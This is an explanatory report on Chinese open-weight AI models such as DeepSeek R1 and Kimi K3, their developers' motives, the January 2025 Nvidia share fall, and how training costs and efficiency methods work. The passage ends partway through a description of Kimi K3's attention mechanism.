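# Chinese open-weight AI models and their effect on US frontier developers

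## What are open-weight models, and why do Chinese developers publish them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without going through its developer. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers use the model through an app or a paid connection. The leading American companies sell their most capable models in closed form. Since January 2025, Chinese companies have several times published open-weight models that were nearly as capable as the best American ones and usually cheaper to use. Two of these releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, coincided with large falls in technology share prices.

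### Weights, tokens, training and inference

The models in this report are large language models, which generate text and computer code by predicting what comes next. As Krywko explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026), such a model is an enormous collection of numbers. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model while an algorithm adjusts these numbers, called parameters, until the model's predictions become good. The weights are, for practical purposes, the parameters' values when training ends. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the technology newsletter Interconnected, the download is 1.56 terabytes, more than many personal computers can store.

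Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model's API price is what its developer charges other companies to use the model in their software, in dollars per million tokens.

Training a model and running it to answer requests, which is called inference, place different demands on hardware. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, borrow the distinction between a stock and a flow to explain the difference. A company can train a model with a fixed stock of chips, which it assembles once and runs for weeks or months. Inference is a continuing flow, and the computing power it needs grows with the number of users and how much they ask. A company may therefore have enough chips to train a very good model but too few to serve everyone who wants to use it.

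Most of the large Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which reduces the computation needed for inference by activating only a small part of the weights for each token. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3 percent, are active for each token. The machine must still hold all the weights in memory, because the next token may need a different part of them.

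### What a downloader gets, and what is missing

The developer's licence determines what users may do with a downloaded model. DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive licence common in software, and invited users to sell products based on the model and to train other models on its outputs. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 has more conditions. Anyone may run, copy, modify, redistribute and sell the model, but a company that hosts models for others and has revenue above $20 million over any twelve months must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Interconnected called the revenue threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds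 it.

People use the weights in three ways. Some run the model on their own machines, which keeps their data in-house. Some fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own material, such as legal documents. Others host it and sell access, often in competition with the developer, and they start quickly. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, found nine companies selling access to that Chinese model on the marketplace OpenRouter one day after its weights came out. Willison (2026) counted seven for K3 on the day its weights came out.

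Downloading an open-weight model does not give someone the means to rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, expects an open-source AI model to come with its training code and data, and few Chinese releases do. Developers generally keep the training data, the procedures for preparing them and the training code private, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave DeepSeek zero for explaining how it acquired its data. The term "open source" partly obscures these omissions, because Chinese officials and companies mostly use it loosely. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that, for AI models, the term primarily means open weights.

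James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that users might not know what is in an open-weight model or whether it sends data back to its developer. The weights are numbers and cannot send data by themselves, but the software that runs them can. Moonshot tells users who load K3 with one popular library to allow code supplied with the model to run. A careful organisation can inspect that code but not the training data.

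Hardware is the more immediate obstacle. CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor of the same size as K3, needs a server with about eight specialised Nvidia chips. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more for K3. Both figures could be right if about eight chips are enough to hold the weights and 64 are needed to serve many users efficiently. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to work at full capacity. Downloaders also get no support, and Moonshot provides K3 "as is", with no warranty and no liability for what the model produces. For most people, using an open-weight model therefore means renting it from a host.

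### Who the developers are

The main American developers of frontier models, the most capable models publicly available at a given date, are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models but keep their best ones closed. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did much to popularise open weights with its Llama model in 2023, and the practice did not originate in China.

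DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, lists Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among Moonshot's backers, and Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reports a valuation of about $50 billion ahead of a possible listing in Hong Kong. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, is a Beijing company that makes the GLM models, and its shares already trade in Hong Kong. MiniMax is a smaller start-up in Shanghai.

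The other developers are large companies with older businesses. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has China's largest cloud-computing operation, and its Qwen team has produced one of the most downloaded families of open models. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models. The phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan also develop models. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares their entry to Apple and DoorDash building language models from scratch. Unlike these companies, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed.

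Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese developers have all had to use weaker or domestic chips, or get advanced ones by other routes.

### Why publish the weights?

A company that gives away its weights lets competitors sell its product. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot once made this objection. In a March 2024 interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues, he said that a company with the leading model would very likely be irrational to open it, and that laggards might do so to stir things up. Moonshot was then selling a closed model, which, according to Interconnected, was received so poorly that the company decided to open later generations. By August 2025 Yang was describing openness as part conviction and part market tactics. He said openness did little to improve the underlying model but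 brought in customers who built on it, such as a start-up that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of Kimi K2.

Z.ai followed a similar path. Its flagship model was closed-weight in 2024, and Li Zixuan, a product director there, has said that DeepSeek R1's fame changed the minds of Z.ai's managers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reproduces remarks in which he described the plan as enlarging the cake first and taking a bite afterwards, through paid access and partnerships. These accounts agree that developers who are behind their rivals get noticed by releasing open models.

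Li also gave trust as a reason. He said American customers "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese, so Z.ai had to be open to enter the American market. A bank that runs GLM on its own servers sends no data to Beijing, and nobody can cut off its access. Z.ai emphasized the protection against being cut off in June 2026, when it announced GLM-5.2 days after US officials had briefly disrupted some foreign users' access to two Anthropic models. In a post that Gordon quotes, the company wrote that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment".

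Outside analysts disagree about how much the chip shortage explains why Chinese developers publish their weights. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it launched K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights "unlocks" the capacity that other companies have already built. Those companies supply the chips, and the model reaches users whom Moonshot could not serve. Kotasthane and colleagues think the shortage is at most a secondary factor. They argue that Chinese cloud providers have had idle capacity for inference, and that if scarcity drove openness, the companies with the fewest chips would publish and those with the most would not. Yet Alibaba has the most chips in China and has published more than anyone, while small start-ups tried at first to keep their models closed. Meta also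 published Llama, though it faced no export controls.

Later events have weakened the part of this argument about Alibaba. In 2026 the company sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster attributes to its having the infrastructure to serve users and other cloud products to sell them. It published weights again with Qwen 3.8. By November, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, it had released its newest flagship without weights, though security worries and proposed export rules may have contributed. ByteDance also has large data centres and has stayed closed. The companies best able to serve their own customers have thus been the ones holding models back lately, roughly as the chip explanation predicts. Idle capacity elsewhere in China is little help to a start-up that has to pay for it.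 Scarcity seems a real motive for Moonshot and a weak one for Alibaba, and Chan does not claim that it explains everything.

Alibaba's cloud business is the better explanation for its open releases. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models raise demand for AI and so for inference, which the cloud business sells. Alibaba gains more if Qwen becomes the standard that others build on, and Kotasthane and colleagues count more than 200,000 models derived from it. Chipmakers benefit too, because public weights let Huawei and its domestic rivals tune their chips and software directly to a popular model. Huawei said that its Ascend chips ran Kimi K3.1 Pro from the first day. Chinese developers also learn from one another's releases, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee compares to a study group.

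It is less clear that a standard of this kind locks users in. Kotasthane and colleagues concede that derivative models are not the same as lock-in, which would require switching to be expensive, and they judge that it is not yet expensive. They also propose a more aggressive motive, that Chinese developers release free models to destroy the American labs' pricing power. Free models may well have that effect, but the executives whom Kotasthane and colleagues quote do not state it as an aim. Liang Wenfeng came closest in 2024, when he said that the advantages of closed models are temporary, but he then called open source more a cultural behaviour than a commercial one.

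The Chinese state encourages all this, though it does not seem to have started it. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and suggest that admiration abroad persuaded officials that open models could increase China's influence. In July 2025, six months after R1's release, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that China actively promotes open-source development, according to China Daily. President Xi Jinping attended the same annual conference in person on 17 July 2026, the day after K3's launch. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes.

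Gordon took the speech as a commitment to keep releasing models openly. Webster reads it more cautiously, and the text supports him. Right after openness, Xi said that AI must be "secure and controllable", and the phrase about open source dates from a 2017 government plan, before models of this kind existed. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees an opportunity for Beijing to make the world dependent on Chinese technology, but expects stricter rules on what companies may release. In October 2026 the government did propose export licences for the most advanced models. State support therefore looks conditional, and it rests on commercial motives that could also change. Schaefer points out that as models become more expensive to train, developers will be more tempted by the revenue from keeping them closed.

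Developers often sell access to a new model before they publish its weights, so the table below gives both dates. The date for Kimi K2 Thinking comes from a company post that TestingCatalog (2025) reproduces. The dates for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

| Model | Developer | First available | Weights published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
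| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 6 November 2025 | TestingCatalog |
| DeepSeek V4 (preview) | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | Willison |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | Cheung and Wang |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Metro Libre |

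## What happened when DeepSeek R1 was released in January 2025?

DeepSeek developed R1 from V3, a general-purpose model that it published in late December 2024 and that few people outside the field noticed. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated its performance as comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two general-purpose models then on sale. DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a weaker version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with US export rules. The report put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research, and investors focused on that figure a month later.

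### From V3 to R1

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model in 2024 with o1. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company turned V3 into a reasoning model, starting with an experiment called R1-Zero.

In that experiment DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each output, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. For every question the model produced a group of answers. A simple program then checked whether each mathematical result was right or whether each piece of code passed its tests. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its weight in training is

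*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Comparing answers within a group avoids the need to train a second large model to estimate how good each answer should be. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its earlier steps without being programmed to.

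R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate reasoning examples, kept about 600,000 correct ones, and added about 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks. It then retrained V3 on the whole set and did a last round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also used these 800,000 examples to fine-tune six much smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and released them along with R1.

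The table gives the launch scores from *DeepSeek-R1*, next to those of the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024.

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 subjects | 90.8% | 91.8% |
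| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service is hard to reach from mainland China. Differences of a point or less therefore mean little. The scores still support the claim in DeepSeek's release notice that R1 matched o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, though R1 was well behind o1 on factual recall.

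*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that by July 2026, comparisons of leading models included long office projects that end in a finished spreadsheet or presentation, whereas R1 at its launch was worse than V3 at using software tools and holding long conversations.

### A week without a reaction

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, at less than a tenth of o1's price per token. The release did not surprise specialists, who, Semafor reported, had followed DeepSeek with admiration for most of a year. Semafor also reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, was already calling DeepSeek's success the industry's "Sputnik moment" in early January. According to the newsletter Surface Area, few news outlets covered the release and Nvidia's shares did not move. American AI shares rallied that Wednesday because President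 Trump had announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Moonshot AI had announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, with no more effect on the market. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) gives Kimi k1.5's reported AIME score as 77.5 percent.

The news spread from Friday 24 January, when Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published a 12,000-word case for betting against Nvidia's shares, with DeepSeek as one of his reasons. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, a summary of a MarketWatch article, he saw 35 people reading it the next day. Then two well-known technology investors shared it with their combined 4.4 million followers on X. Another investor, Marc Andreessen, publicly made the Sputnik comparison.

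DeepSeek released its app, initially running on V3, on 10 January, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Economy Middle East reports that the app ranked 31st among free apps in Apple's US store a couple of days before it reached number one on Sunday 26 January. More than 80 percent of all its downloads had come in the previous seven days.

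Taboga explains the delay by saying that prices moved once figures on the app's use and outside analyses of the model had circulated. This fits the timing, since the unknown Chinese app passed ChatGPT on a day when the stock exchanges were closed, and most fund managers would grasp that news more easily than a benchmark table in a technical paper. But it also suggests that the market was slow to react to public information. The training cost had been public since December and the benchmark scores since 20 January, so the weekend brought hardly any new facts about how the model worked or what it cost, though many more people had now heard the existing ones. Surface Area called the week's silence perhaps the biggest "dropped ball" in memory by financial journalists, traders and money managers.

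Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* rejects the DeepSeek explanation because the delay seems so odd. It suggests that traders may have been tipped off about Trump's plan for tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which he announced later that Monday, though it concedes that it cannot prove this. As evidence, it points out that Nvidia's shares did not fall again after the announcement. Apple's 3.3 percent rise that day counts against this theory, because Apple depends on processors made in Taiwan and its shares should also have fallen on such a leak.

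### The falls of 27 January

Selling began in Asia, where shares of SoftBank, the Japanese investment group and a leading partner in Stargate, fell 8.3 percent. It spread to Europe, where shares of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, also fell, and reached New York on Monday morning. Nvidia closed at $118.58, down 16.9 percent from Friday. Its loss in market value was more than twice the previous one-day record for any company, $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

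Estimates of Nvidia's one-day loss in market value differ slightly. The Edge Singapore reported $589 billion, Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* reported $593 billion, and Athrappully (2025), in *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*, reported $593.7 billion. Athrappully used a closing price seven cents lower than the usual one, but that explains less than $2 billion of the difference. The rest probably comes from different share counts, since data providers do not always use the same one. Each share lost $24.04, so a loss of $589 billion implies about 24.5 billion shares and a loss of $593 billion implies about 24.7 billion.

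Shares in some companies that had gained from the AI boom without making chips or models fell further than Nvidia's. Investors had bought shares in electricity producers because data centres need so much power, and *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports that shares in one of them, Vistra, fell more than 28 percent. The table adds figures from NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

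| Company or index | Business | Change on 27 January 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Electricity | more than −28% | Hansen and Alpert |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −21.5% | Hansen and Alpert |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | −20.8% | Hansen and Alpert |
| Marvell | Chips | −19.1% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| Broadcom | Chips | −17.4% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −17% | NBC DFW |
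| Oracle | Data centres, software | −14% | NBC DFW |
| Arm | Chip designs | more than −10% | Tom's Hardware |
| Alphabet (Google) | Internet, cloud, AI models | −4.2% | Hansen and Alpert |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud | −2.1% | Hansen and Alpert |
| Meta | Social networks, AI models | +1.9% | Hansen and Alpert |
| Apple | Phones and computers | +3.3% | Hansen and Alpert |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | Chip companies | −9.2% | Hawaii Tribune-Herald |
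| Nasdaq Composite | Technology-heavy index | −3.1% | NBC DFW |

### What investors and analysts said

Market commentators raised two different worries that Monday. In AFP's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), Kathleen Brooks of the trading platform XTB said that China was challenging American dominance in technology and might win the AI race. That would be bad for American model developers, but chipmakers could still sell to the winner if export controls allowed it. The other worry was about demand for chips. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, said that if DeepSeek really had built a better product, the world might need fewer chips, less new power generation and fewer large data centres. David Morrison of Trade Nation said that low-priced Chinese models had forced investors to reconsider capital spending and share valuations.

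Much of the press exaggerated the worry about chips. For example, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) compared the reported cost of developing o1 with the figure of under $6 million, which was the cost of V3's final training run and excluded R1's reasoning training.

Other analysts called the fear premature on the same day. The investment bank Cantor wrote that the idea of a peak in chip spending was "farthest from the truth" and that progress in AI would increase the industry's demand for computing power. Brian Colello of the research firm Morningstar doubted that cloud companies would pause their plans, because demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. He kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share, above Monday's closing price but below Friday's, which implied that the shares had been overpriced before the fall. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, a well-known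 optimist about technology shares, told clients to buy. He argued that launching a competitive chatbot was a much smaller thing than building AI infrastructure, and that no major American company would build on DeepSeek. Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" and added that running such models takes large numbers of its chips. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its point about running the models was sound, because a reasoning model generates far more tokens per answer than an ordinary one.

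The disagreement is about how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper. Suppose a new method cuts the computing power needed for a task to a tenth. Demand for chips falls if people then run five times as many tasks, and rises if they run twenty times as many. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. In January 2025 nobody had good evidence about which case applied to AI, so a large fall in Nvidia's shares was a defensible response, even if its timing was strange.

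### The following year

Public excitement about DeepSeek did not last. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) counted posts on that social network about five families of AI models from January 2025 to August 2026. Posts about DeepSeek reached the highest weekly peak of the five when R1 launched, then fell to a low, flat level.

Spending on chips kept growing. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, the first full quarter after R1, to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to Taboga. The cloud companies also raised their budgets. In February 2025, a week after the fall, Alphabet told investors that it planned about $75 billion of capital spending for the year. By October it had raised that to between $91 billion and $93 billion. Amazon raised its plan from about $100 billion to about $125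 billion over the same months.

Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion after its shares fell, the Milwaukee Independent reported. A year later, Fintool, a financial research service, put the company's value at nearly $5 trillion, well above the roughly $3.5 trillion it was worth on the Friday before the fall. Reinicke described the idea that AI had become much easier and cheaper to develop as "largely a mirage so far" in *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*.

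That verdict goes a little too far, because cheap models did arrive and people used them heavily. Taboga estimates that weekly use of all models on the marketplace OpenRouter grew about fourteenfold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 7.49 trillion a year later. Some of this growth came from OpenRouter itself becoming more popular. Taboga reads the episode as an example of the Jevons paradox. The figures are consistent with that, but they don't show how much of the growth came from lower prices rather than from better models and more demanding tasks. Investors were asking on 27 January whether demand for AI chips would fall, and the figures show that it did not.

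## How cheap are these models to train and run?

The $5.576 million that alarmed investors in January 2025 was the cost of renting enough chips for one DeepSeek training run. The figure holds up well for that run, but it leaves out what DeepSeek had spent earlier to make a successful run possible. It also had little to do with what the model cost to operate or what customers paid.

### What the $5.576 million covers

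The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates the model's training cost by multiplying chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage of training | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
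| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably paid no such rent. The total excludes salaries, earlier research, and the trial runs in which DeepSeek compared architectures, algorithms and data. It includes the purchase of the chips only through the hourly rate. DeepSeek reports that the final run never broke down badly enough to force a return to an earlier saved version, so any failed runs belong to the excluded research.

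During post-training, V3 learned part of its reasoning from the outputs of an internal R1-series model, which helps explain why the table lists only $10,000 for that stage. The table does not include the cost of developing the R1-series model.

R1 added little to the training cost. DeepSeek later reported in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper (September 2025), cited by Taboga, that the computing for R1's reinforcement learning cost about $294,000. That brings the total for V3 and R1 to roughly $5.9 million. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed how much computing R1 used because the amount was large. A disclosure by another Chinese developer makes the small figure believable. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $0.53 million for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, which took three weeks on 512 H800 chips.

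### Could the chips have done the work?

A standard approximation gives the arithmetic that a training run needs. For each token, the model multiplies every active weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total is therefore

6 × active weights × tokens = 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

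The research organisation Epoch AI converts operations into money with a formula that also works as a check on DeepSeek's hours:

cost = operations / (peak speed of the chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Epoch AI uses the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which the H800 matches. At that speed, V3's pre-training would have taken about 923,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek reports 2,664,000, so its chips averaged about 35 percent of the peak. DeepSeek did most of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has a peak twice as high, and its chips averaged only 17 percent of that. The reported hours were enough to pre-train V3 without exceptional engineering.

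Other developers' figures support this. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that training took about 6 million H200-hours for Apertus-70B, an openly documented model that uses all its 70 billion weights for each of about 15 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, its chips ran at about 29 percent of their 16-bit peak. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, fewer than V3, so final runs costing single-digit millions of dollars are not unique to China.

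*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price per chip-hour. But none of these calculations can confirm that V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, because outsiders can check a published model's size but not the amount of training data. Training on twice as many tokens would have taken twice the computation.

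In November 2025, the press reported a rumour that Kimi K2 Thinking cost $4.6 million to train. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion training tokens for the underlying model, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. By the same calculation as before, at V3's speed and $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $4.8 million. The rumoured figure is about right for one training run but a poor guide to the cost of developing the model. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin said that the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

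### What the company spent, and what American models cost

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions made for China. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, about 4 percent of that total. Patel's team put spending on chips at well over $500 million, total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek has not confirmed these estimates. The machines also served customers, supported research on other models and ran High-Flyer's trading, so only part of the $1.6 billion went toward V3. The full cost of developing V3 lies somewhere between $5.576 million and $1.6 billion, and only DeepSeek could give the actual figure.

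Taboga quotes estimates for American models from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field: $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These are also computing costs of training, so they are more comparable to the $5.576 million figure than a company's whole budget would be.

The Llama estimate is 30 times DeepSeek's figure, mostly because Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, 11 times as many as V3 activates. The remaining factor of nearly three must come from differences in training speed, the amount of data and the price per hour of chip time used in each estimate.

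GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and training gets cheaper every year. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls fourfold a year, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a fall of up to tenfold. Over 21 months, GPT-4's $79 million training cost would fall to about $7 million at the slower rate and to less than $2 million at the faster one. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the slower trend, but its cost was within the expected range. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closer contemporary of V3, cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Patel and colleagues. DeepSeek therefore still had an advantage, but a much smaller one than the headlines suggested.

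### How DeepSeek saved computation

Mixture of experts accounts for the largest saving in training. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a network that transforms the representation of one token at a time. In an ordinary model, every token goes through the whole network. V3 replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and the layer runs only the eight with the highest scores, plus a shared expert that handles every token. It then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

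If the model routes most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little, and the other chips have to wait for the ones holding the busy experts. Earlier designs penalised the model for uneven routing, which made it worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

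Compressing attention memory mainly saves money after training. Attention is the part of each layer that lets a token draw on earlier tokens. For every earlier token, it uses two lists of numbers, a key that determines how relevant the token is and a value that holds the information to pass on. The machine stores these lists to avoid recomputing them, so the memory they take up grows with the length of the conversation. With long texts, this memory limits how many users a chip can serve at once. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one short list per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in memory at about 93 percent.

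Low-precision arithmetic lowers the cost of each operation. Developers usually train models with 16- or 32-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplications in V3's training, which in theory doubles their speed. But an 8-bit number covers a narrow range, and one unusually large value can ruin the accuracy of all the numbers that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each group of 128 activations, the intermediate values in the calculation, its own scale. It also moved partial sums into 32-bit arithmetic at regular intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error from 16-bit training.

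The export-compliant H800 had slower connections to other chips. V3's experts were spread across many machines, and sending tokens between machines would have taken about as long as the computing itself. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled the work so that chips computed with one batch of data while transferring another.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Simple programs marked the answers, which saved both labour and computing. Most of the cost is in generating the model's attempts. The method works best where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, which is one reason R1's gains were largest in mathematics and coding.

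Mixture of experts predates DeepSeek by years, and according to Patel and colleagues, American labs had already been training in 8-bit arithmetic for some time. They regarded the compressed attention memory, which DeepSeek published in May 2024, as a real innovation, and they expected Western labs to copy any published improvement almost immediately.

### What Kimi K3 added

*DeepSeek*, a review of the company's methods by Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), concluded that the company's success had shifted research towards better algorithms and data and away from simply adding parameters and computing power. Kimi K3 relies on both approaches. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the model's technical report argues that open developers have neglected base model size and will fall further behind closed ones unless they increase it.

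K3 activates 104 billion weights per token, nearly three times as many as V3, so training it on the same number of tokens takes nearly three times as much arithmetic, before any gain in efficiency. Moonshot offset some of that by making K3 sparser. Each expert layer uses 16 of its 896 routed experts, where K2 used 8 of 384. The layer also halves the length of the lists of numbers it sends to those experts, which cuts the traffic between chips.

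The main new method is Kimi Delta Attention. DeepSeek's compressed memory still grows with every token, while Kimi Delta Attention keeps a table of fixed size. In K3 the table, *S*, has 128 rows and 128 columns for each attention head, one of the 96 units that work side by side in a layer. When a token arrives with key *k* and value *v*, the head updates the table in two steps:

*S*′ = Diag(*α*) *S*

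*S*_new = *S*′ + *β* *k* (*v* − *S*′ᵀ*k*)ᵀ

The first line fades old information. *α* contains a separate rate for each row, so some rows can keep their contents through a long document while others lose them within a few tokens. In the second line, *S*′ᵀ*k* is the value that the table currently returns for this key. The head subtracts it from the new value and writes only the difference, scaled by *β*. The work per token stays the same however long the document is.

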